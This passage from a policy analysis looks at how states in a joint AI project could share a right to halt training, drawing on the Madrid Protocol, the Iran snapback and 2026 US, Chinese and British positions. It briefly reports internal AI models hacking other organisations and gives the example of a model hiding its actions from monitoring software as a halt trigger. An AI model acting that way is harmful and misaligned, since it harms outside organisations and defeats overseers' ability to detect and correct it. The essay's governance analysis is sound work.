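Replacing the convention with a ban added little to Australia's voting power, since Australia could have blocked mining under the convention too. But it would have had to object each time another country proposed an area, perhaps against growing commercial and diplomatic pressure. Under a ban, the states that want to mine have to seek a change. A cautious state in a joint AI project might likewise prefer a fixed limit on training to a halt right it had to use repeatedly against a more powerful partner.

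The US objected to the draft ban in 1991 because lifting it would have required every state with a vote at Antarctic Treaty meetings to agree. There were 26 of these "consultative parties", and any one of them could have kept the ban in place for ever. The US signed after the negotiators added a way out. The result is in Article 25 of *The Protocol on Environmental Protection to the Antarctic Treaty*, or the Madrid Protocol for short, which works as follows:

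1. Until 2048, fifty years after the protocol took effect, the parties can change it only if all the consultative parties agree.
2. After that, any consultative party can call a review conference. If nobody calls one, the ban simply continues.
3. The conference can adopt an amendment by a majority of all the parties, as long as the majority includes three-quarters of the 26 states that were consultative parties in 1991. That means at least 20 of them.
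4. An amendment that lifts the mining ban must include a binding legal regime for deciding whether mining is acceptable and on what conditions.
5. The amendment takes effect once three-quarters of the current consultative parties have ratified it, including all 26 of the original ones.
6. If it has not taken effect within three years of its adoption, any party can give notice that it is leaving the protocol. Its departure takes effect two years later.

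The fifth step still lets any of the 26 states keep the ban in force for those that remain, while the sixth lets a frustrated state leave. But the US cannot reach the sixth step alone. First, 19 of the other 25 original states must vote for an amendment, so any seven of them can prevent it from leaving. The exit clause raised the number of states needed to hold the US to the ban from one to seven, but this change applies only from 2048. Even if a conference adopted an amendment that year, the US could not leave under this clause before 2053.

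The US accepted a very limited right to leave. It could do so because the mining ban required it to give up little in 1991, when nobody was about to mine Antarctica. But a leading state that had to stop an AI training run would start losing its lead at once, and a right to leave decades later would be useless to it.

A joint AI project could still use the same structure with shorter periods. Suppose any member could halt a run, and after a month the members could vote on new safety conditions for restarting it. If three-quarters of them approved the conditions but the halting state still refused, the others could leave after another two months and resume the work. In a project of nine states, the leading state would need six others to vote with it before it could leave this way. It would have some protection against a single obstructive rival, and a cautious state would know that any three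 members could together block the departure.

If seven members left to continue the run, the cautious state would still be exposed, because their leaving would not make the run any safer. Similarly, a state that left the Antarctic protocol could damage the environment that the remaining members were trying to protect. No state can use the exit before 2048, so there is no evidence yet of how well the arrangement would hold if one wanted to leave. In 2016 the treaty parties reaffirmed their "strong and unequivocal commitment" to the mining ban, according to the Australian Antarctic Division's *The Madrid Protocol*.

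### The Iran snapback

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), contained a provision much closer to a unilateral halt right. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The other participants were the US, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union.

The Western governments worried that Iran might break the limits after receiving sanctions relief. A new sanctions resolution would need nine of the Security Council's fifteen votes and no veto, so Russia or China could have blocked it. Resolution 2231, which the Council adopted unanimously in July 2015, avoided this problem. If a participant reported that Iran was in serious breach, the old sanctions would return automatically unless the Council passed a resolution within 30 days to continue the relief. JURIST's *UN Security Council revives Iran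 sanctions after breaches of nuclear non-proliferation treaty* (2025) notes that this procedure was meant to keep permanent members from vetoing the sanctions.

| | Ordinary sanctions | Snapback |
|---|---|---|
| What the Council votes on | Imposing sanctions | Continuing the relief |
| What one permanent member's veto does | Prevents sanctions | Brings sanctions back |
| What happens if the Council cannot agree | Iran keeps its relief | Iran loses its relief after 30 days |

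Under the 2015 Iran nuclear deal, the US, Britain and France could each start the 30-day process for restoring UN sanctions and then veto the resolution to continue sanctions relief, so each could end the relief alone. Germany could start the process but had no veto, so the relief would have ended only if a permanent member vetoed the resolution or it got too few votes to pass.

The right reassured the governments that trusted Iran least. It also helped them grant sanctions relief early, because they could reverse it without Russia's permission. These governments were not weak, but in this deal they were in the position of a cautious member, since they feared that a partner would break the rules and that the others would protect it.

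Iran had several reasons to accept the snapback. The resolution ended sanctions under earlier Council resolutions once Iran had taken its first agreed steps. The trigger covered only Iran's nuclear commitments, so disputes over its missiles or regional role were not valid grounds for using it. The right to trigger a snapback would expire in 2025 (FDD, 2020). Iran had also declared in the deal that it would treat the return of sanctions as grounds to stop meeting its own commitments. A state that used the snapback therefore risked losing the limits it was trying to enforce, which discouraged frivolous use.

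Russia gave up its ability to protect Iran from the return of sanctions but kept its veto over everything else. It had already voted for those sanctions, and the resolution partly protected contracts that companies signed in the meantime. Russia also had its own interest in preventing an Iranian bomb. It probably would not have accepted such a mechanism if it had been open-ended or could have applied to Russia's own conduct.

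### Who could still use the right

The US left the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018. Its unusually strong right to restore UN sanctions, known as the snapback, was not enough to keep it in after a change of president. In August 2020 it tried to use the right anyway. The US argued that leaving the deal had not affected its rights under resolution 2231, which still named it as a participant, in a legal argument that the United Nations (2020) circulated. Most members of the Security Council disagreed, including Britain and France, and the Council took no action. A month later the US declared that the sanctions were back, but most other governments ignored it.

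That dispute was about who held the right, not whether Iran had broken the deal. The founders of a joint AI project could avoid a similar dispute by specifying whether a member that leaves, or stops paying its share, can still call a halt. Letting such a member keep the right would be hard to defend, because it could stall the others while it continued its own work at home.

Britain, France and Germany did not have this problem because they were still in the deal. On 28 August 2025, they notified the Council of "significant non-performance" by Iran, which had long exceeded the deal's limits on uranium enrichment. On 19 September, only four of the fifteen members voted to continue the relief, so nobody needed a veto. Russia and China proposed a delay until 18 April 2026 for more diplomacy, but the Council rejected this on 26 September, as Jewish Virtual Library's *Security Council Resolution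 on Technical Extension of Resolution 2231* (2025) records. The 30 days ran out the next evening in New York. The old resolutions returned on 28 September, according to Arms Control Association's *UN Security Council Resolutions on Iran*.

Iran, Russia and China hold that the restored sanctions have no legal force, while Western governments treat them as binding. One procedural objection, set out in a letter that the United Nations (2025) circulated before the sanctions returned, is that a state must first take its complaint through the deal's own dispute process. The three European governments reply that they activated that process in January 2020. Iran, Russia and China also maintain that resolution 2231 expired on schedule in October 2025, ending the remaining restrictions.

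The snapback changed the law, at least in the opinion of the states that used it, but it could not make Russia or China enforce the sanctions. A legal right to halt a training run would have the same weakness without a physical switch to enforce it.

Two other features of the snapback would need to change before an AI project could copy it. First, sanctions relief continued during the 30 days, whereas a government that feared a training run would want it stopped immediately and debated afterwards. Second, once the relief ended, the Council could restore it only by passing a new resolution, which any permanent member could veto. A halt on those terms could last indefinitely, which would make the mechanism much harder for a leading state to accept.

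### Exits, time limits and narrow triggers

| Agreement | What one state could do alone | What made this acceptable to others |
|---|---|---|
| UN Charter | A permanent member could block sanctions or force | Free discussion, a stronger Assembly and a way to leave |
| Baruch Plan | Under the Soviet demand, a permanent member could block punishment | Nothing; neither side gave way |
| Madrid Protocol | Any of 26 states could keep the mining ban in force | An exit, available only after 2048 and a failed amendment |
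| Iran snapback | The US, Britain or France could end sanctions relief | A narrow trigger, a ten-year limit and Iran's threat to stop complying |

None of these agreements let another state stop a leading power's most valuable programme. The mining ban restricted something the US was not doing, and the snapback applied only to Iran. The two successful bargains over a power to stop something are still useful, because in each the reluctant state accepted that power once its use was limited.

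An exit right did the most to win over the US in the Antarctic talks, even though the US could use it only after decades and with broad support. This fits the theory that an exit right can matter even if no one uses it.

Time limits have a drawback, which the Iran case illustrates. The European governments started the clock about seven weeks before their right expired. If they had waited much longer, they would have lost it, and although Russia and China offered a six-month extension, the Europeans did not accept their terms. A halt right with a fixed end date could similarly push a worried government to call a halt just before the deadline, when it might otherwise have waited for better evidence. The members could reduce this pressure by letting the right lapse only after the project had passed agreed safety tests. (Intelsat's 60-day limit was less risky in this respect, because it applied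 to each dispute separately and the power to object did not run out.)

A narrow trigger may suit both sides best, but only if someone other than the halting state decides whether the conditions for a halt exist. The snapback did not require this. A participant only had to notify the Council of an issue that it "believes constitutes significant non-performance", as quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program and UN Sanctions Reimposition* (2026). Iran could have cited inspectors' reports against a baseless complaint, but no court or panel could have stopped sanctions from returning.

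For a joint AI project, the trigger for a halt could be a specific test result, such as a model hiding its actions from monitoring software in a test that all members have agreed on. A single state could then halt the run at once, and independent experts would have a few weeks to repeat the test. If they got the same result, the halt would continue until the developers had fixed the problem. A rival could not easily invent such a result. But a cautious state would have no right to halt the run over a danger nobody had thought to test for, so it might also want the right to a short halt without any trigger.

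## What governments have said about pausing AI and sharing control

In 2026, governments often spoke about pausing AI and keeping humans in charge of it, but hardly ever about giving one another the power to stop it. A government still makes its own decision if it pauses by choice, or if it pauses alongside a rival and resumes when the rival does. A halt right would let another state make that decision.

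Public statements are weak evidence of what these governments would accept, because the governments were also bargaining. A leading state that would accept some limits may want to sound unwilling before talks begin. A weaker state may ask for less than it wants to avoid driving the leading state away. Actions that require a government to give something up are usually more informative.

### The American refusal

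The pressure for a pause came largely from AI companies. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that some of their internal models had hacked other organisations. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (Center for American Progress, 2026) reports that both companies paused training on their new models and largely resumed after strengthening their safeguards. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter urging the US government to support international efforts to pace automated AI development, which OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the whole industry to slow down. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind agreed the same day, according to *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026), but the US and Chinese governments did not.

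On 8 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads AI talks with China, had already ruled out a pause. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," he said, as quoted by the Center for American Progress. In June, he had said that America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*).

Taken literally, Bessent's remark leaves room for a joint pause, since his only objection was that China would not take part. The Center notes that Chinese cooperation might therefore change the American position, or might not. The remark is consistent with either, because a government that wanted a joint pause and one that wanted to race whatever its rival did would both refuse to pause alone.

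A government that sincerely wanted a joint pause might still reject a halt right. Either side could end a joint pause if the other cheated, but under a halt right the US might have to stop because another member, such as China or New Zealand, had decided it should. Bessent's objection would apply if China stayed outside the joint AI project, because it could keep working during a halt. Joining would let China call a halt itself, and would remove Bessent's objection only if a halt reliably stopped China's own work too.

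In July, two leading American developers paused training without any promise that Chinese developers would do the same. The pauses suggest that a leading state could tolerate short halts. But the companies chose when to stop and resume, so their example isn't evidence that a state would let someone else call a halt.

President Trump raised a broader objection at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, where he opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). A halt right held by other governments would surely count as such regulation. His administration has preferred voluntary arrangements, such as the safety commitments that six American companies signed on 29 September, which Hiscott and Hendrycks describe in *Six AI Companies Sign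 White House Accord* (2026).

The administration's actions are also consistent with its stated refusal to slow down. Three days before Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. The US would have had less reason to do this just before the meeting if its refusal were only a bargaining position, though the new restrictions could still have been an attempt to gain leverage.

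### China's conditions

China's foreign ministry also rejected the companies' call to slow down. In mid-September it warned against "fear-mongering" and called for open and inclusive AI development, as Curi and Caputo report in *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says* (2026). This somewhat supports Bessent's claim that China will not pause. But the ministry was responding to American companies, and neither government had made the other a public offer to stop.

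Chinese officials have been much more willing than Trump to endorse international rules. In July 2026, Xi called for shared governance rules and technical standards at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. China has also launched the World AI Cooperation Organization, and in his speech at the launch, Xi said that AI should always remain "under human control" and expressed some openness to cooperation on governing it. However, his reported remarks did not propose a power to stop a member's training.

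In the same speech, Xi emphasised openness, which many observers took to mean models that anyone can download. Once a user has a copy of such a model's weights, neither its developer nor a foreign government can easily withdraw it. Chinese models may therefore attract countries that worry about losing access, but they should appeal less to countries that worry about dangerous models, because a halt called after release would come too late.

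Around the start of September, China's state broadcaster CCTV, which many observers thought was speaking for the government, published two conditions for AI talks with the US. First, the two sides should distinguish security threats from technological competition. Second, the US should prove that any rules apply equally to its own companies before it asks China to restrict models or disclose risks.

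The first condition resembles a leading state's main worry about a halt right. The US might fear that China would call a halt to catch up, and China evidently fears that the US would use safety rules to keep it behind. A narrow trigger, such as a test both had agreed on, would address both fears. The Center for American Progress also quotes a Chinese proposal for "joint testing and possible regulation" of capabilities that could cause serious harm. This is the closest either government has come to suggesting shared control, but the proposal does not specify who would regulate or whether they could stop anything.

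### What the US-China dialogue leaves out

The two governments have been talking since May, and their agreements have remained modest:

| Meeting in 2026 | What the governments agreed on AI |
|---|---|
| Beijing, May | To hold an intergovernmental dialogue |
| Washington, September | To set up a channel for handling AI incidents |
| Shenzhen, November | That humans should take part in military decisions that use AI, according to Bessent |

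Under the Shenzhen agreement, Bessent says, military AI decisions should involve humans (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). China's foreign ministry reported that Xi called for coordination to keep AI under human control, but EconoTimes points out that the ministry's account describes no specific safety mechanism. Even on Bessent's account, each country would keep its own people in charge of its own weapons, and neither would gain a veto over the other's weapons.

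*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that Bessent also expects the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Sharing these methods could help governments agree on when a model is dangerous, which they would need to do before they could use a halt right sensibly. The incident channel could give each side an earlier warning, but these arrangements don't allow a state that receives a warning to make the other side stop.

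Neither government has published a list of forbidden subjects, so outsiders have to infer their limits. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the US has not committed to slowing AI development. In September, Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the US lead. China does not want safety talks to become a way of restraining its companies. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reports that disputes over chips were still unresolved after the November meeting.

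Two outside policy analysts want the agenda to be narrower still. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026), they advise both governments to avoid discussing export controls, pressure on China to restrict its open models, and Chinese access to the most advanced American models. They want officials to share technical methods without making concessions, so that each side adopts safeguards because it finds them useful, not because the other has promised to do the same.

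This advice may well make the dialogue more durable. But a joint AI project would have to settle all three subjects, because it would need rules on who gets chips, who may release a model's weights and who may use the finished system. A halt right would also make one country's restraint depend on another's decision, which MacCarthy and Schonander want the dialogue to avoid.

Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, thinks the US and China should seek agreements that constrain China's AI development somewhat and American capabilities modestly. MacCarthy and Schonander, who cite him, reply that the two countries must first rebuild a minimum of trust. If so, a halt right between the US and China is a long way off, because it would require far more trust than the limits McGuire proposes.

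The easiest subject so far has been keeping advanced models away from people outside both governments. After the May summit, Bessent said the planned protocol was meant to stop "nonstate actors" from obtaining them. Two leading states can agree to restrain others without giving anything up, so progress on this subject is weak evidence that they would restrain themselves.

### The Manchester Compact

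Britain has gone further than either in calling for international oversight. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a committee of MPs that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, in ways that people could not fully understand or be sure of controlling. He wants the G20 group of major economies to agree a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists its four aims:

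- AI does what people want, and "we can tell when it is going wrong and step in".
- Developers tell governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good and that bad actors cannot get hold of it.

The first aim could develop into a halt right, depending on who "we" refers to. If it means developers or their home governments, the US keeps control of American AI and Britain gains only reassurance. If a group of G20 members could step in, the compact would need a threshold for halting work and a way to enforce the halt. Burnham has specified neither, and he has not asked for a British right to stop work in other countries.

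Burnham's own experts have given him a strong argument for such a right. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the government, told him that current safety methods have "significant limitations". There is no reliable proof that these methods will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). If nobody can show in advance that a system will be safe, the ability to stop it becomes more important. If independent experts could inspect a system but not stop it, a cautious state would depend on how the developer responded to their findings.

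Burnham's proposal does not include a halt right, but this is only weak evidence that Britain would not want one. He may have kept his request modest because the US and China both belong to the G20. Trump had rejected global regulation less than two weeks earlier, and a demand to share control of American AI might have ended the discussion. Britain can also offer its institute's expertise in testing models, which does not threaten the US and which Burnham has opened to other countries.

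Timing may be a bigger problem than wording. Britain will not host the G20 summit until November 2027, and Burnham said that waiting until then would be too slow (Reuters, 2026, *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*). His government plans to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December 2026. Governments could adopt standards much faster than they could negotiate a halt right, but unenforceable standards would not stop a dangerous training run.

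### The switch the US already holds

In June 2026, the US government showed that it could cut off AI that people in other countries relied on. On 7 April, Anthropic had announced that its new model, Claude Mythos, had found previously unknown vulnerabilities in software. The company gave access only to selected organisations, so that they could strengthen their defences. This programme, Project Glasswing, grew to 150 organisations in 15 countries. No Chinese institution took part, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused a Chinese think tank's request for access.

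On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards that blocked sensitive questions about cybersecurity and biology. Three days later, the government issued the export-control order that led Anthropic to withdraw both models from everyone.

Fable returned on 1 July. Most accounts give the same date for Mythos, but MacCarthy and Schonander wrote on 14 July that the government still limited it to approved users in the US. If so, foreign users waited longer for Mythos, the more powerful model, than the nearly three weeks usually reported.

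Parekh calls the withdrawal a "brake" on AI and compares it with the OpenAI board's brief dismissal of Sam Altman in 2023 and the companies' own call to slow down in September 2026. The comparison shows that a government can do much more than a company's board, since the government stopped a competitor's product that its own officials did not run. MacCarthy and Schonander call the episode a debacle and a setback to stable AI governance in the US, but conclude from it that controlling AI's dangers requires international cooperation.

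For other countries, the withdrawal is good evidence that the US can already cut off AI they use. But the order applied to access, not training, so it does not prove that the US would halt the development of a model. It also worked because Anthropic ran the models on computers it controlled. The US could not have withdrawn a Chinese model that foreign users had already downloaded.

Foreign governments also have little idea when the US might interrupt their access again. In June, Trump ordered a voluntary framework for managing the release of advanced models, but his administration has kept it secret. The Center for American Progress describes the result as a de facto licensing system. It says OpenAI agreed to a controlled release of its GPT-5.6 model, while Chinese open-weight models are exempt. Members of a joint project with published rules would at least know in advance what could interrupt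 their access.

### Whether others would want the same switch

The June withdrawal makes shared control more attractive to countries that depend on American AI, but it does not clearly make a unilateral halt right more attractive. Those countries lost access because one government could act alone. If every member of a joint AI project could halt it alone, interruptions might become more frequent.

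Suppose five governments, including the US, rely on one model. In any year, each has an independent 10% chance of wanting to withdraw it. These figures are invented, but they show how the rule affects access:

| Who can withdraw the model | Chance of a withdrawal in a year |
|---|---|
| The US alone | 10% |
| Any one of the five | 41% |
| Any two of the five | 8% |
| The US alone, or any two of the other four | 15% |

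A country that cares mainly about access to the model would be worse off if all five members could halt the project unilaterally than if only the US could. It would do slightly better if a halt required any two members to agree, but only if the US gave up its power to act alone. If the US kept that power under its export laws, the joint rule would add another way for the country to lose access.

A cautious state might therefore want it to be easy to halt training, since training might create new dangers, but harder to withdraw a model that its hospitals and companies already use. This would protect it from being cut off by a partner without forcing it to accept a dangerous training run. But a released model can also be dangerous, and a high threshold for withdrawal would make it harder to remove.

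The US has less to gain from any of these rules. It can already stop American companies without a foreign government's consent, so a shared halt right would mostly give other states power over American AI. The US might also have to give up its ability to stop companies on its own, and it would probably be reluctant to do so because it has already used that power to protect what it saw as its security.

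China could offer the US more in return than any other partner. The US reportedly considered acting against Chinese open-weight models but has not done so, and it cannot order a Chinese company to stop training. A reciprocal halt right would give the US that power, much like the exchange of kill switches in Plan A. But neither Washington nor Beijing has proposed such an exchange, and their dispute over chips shows that they are far from agreeing to one.

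Other middle powers have mostly looked for ways to depend less on the US. The European Future AI Initiative would give its members more AI capability of their own. The Blueprint for a partnership of bridge powers has a similar aim, although researchers, not governments, wrote it. Neither plan needs American consent, which a say over American training runs would require. This may explain why governments have preferred to invest in their own AI, even though such investment does nothing to stop a dangerous project elsewhere.

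### Has any government agreed to let another stop its work?

No government appears to have publicly offered another state the power to halt its frontier AI development. The positions closest to such an offer all stop short of it:

| Government | Position on slowing or controlling AI | What other states could do under it |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Rejects a pause while China continues; supports talks on shared risks | Receive warnings and compare testing methods |
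| China | Rejects the companies' call to slow down; supports shared rules and human control | Possibly take part in joint testing and regulation, on terms not yet defined |
| United Kingdom | Wants humans to be able to step in, and independent checks on developers | See reported risks and perhaps help to check safeguards |

This silence is weaker evidence than an explicit refusal, because no government has publicly asked the US to accept a halt right in a joint AI project, and a sensible negotiator would not offer one before knowing what the other members would give in return. Bessent's refusal to pause is also the policy of one administration. A later administration could take a different position, and a serious accident could change the policy quickly.

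The American position is nonetheless discouraging for a cautious state. Trump objects to global controls in general, so he might still object if a halt were less disruptive or required more votes. Bessent's objection is narrower and easier to test. The US could say what evidence of a Chinese pause it would accept, and China could say what inspections it would allow. If both refused to discuss those terms, it would be much harder to believe that either was holding back from a pause only because of the other.
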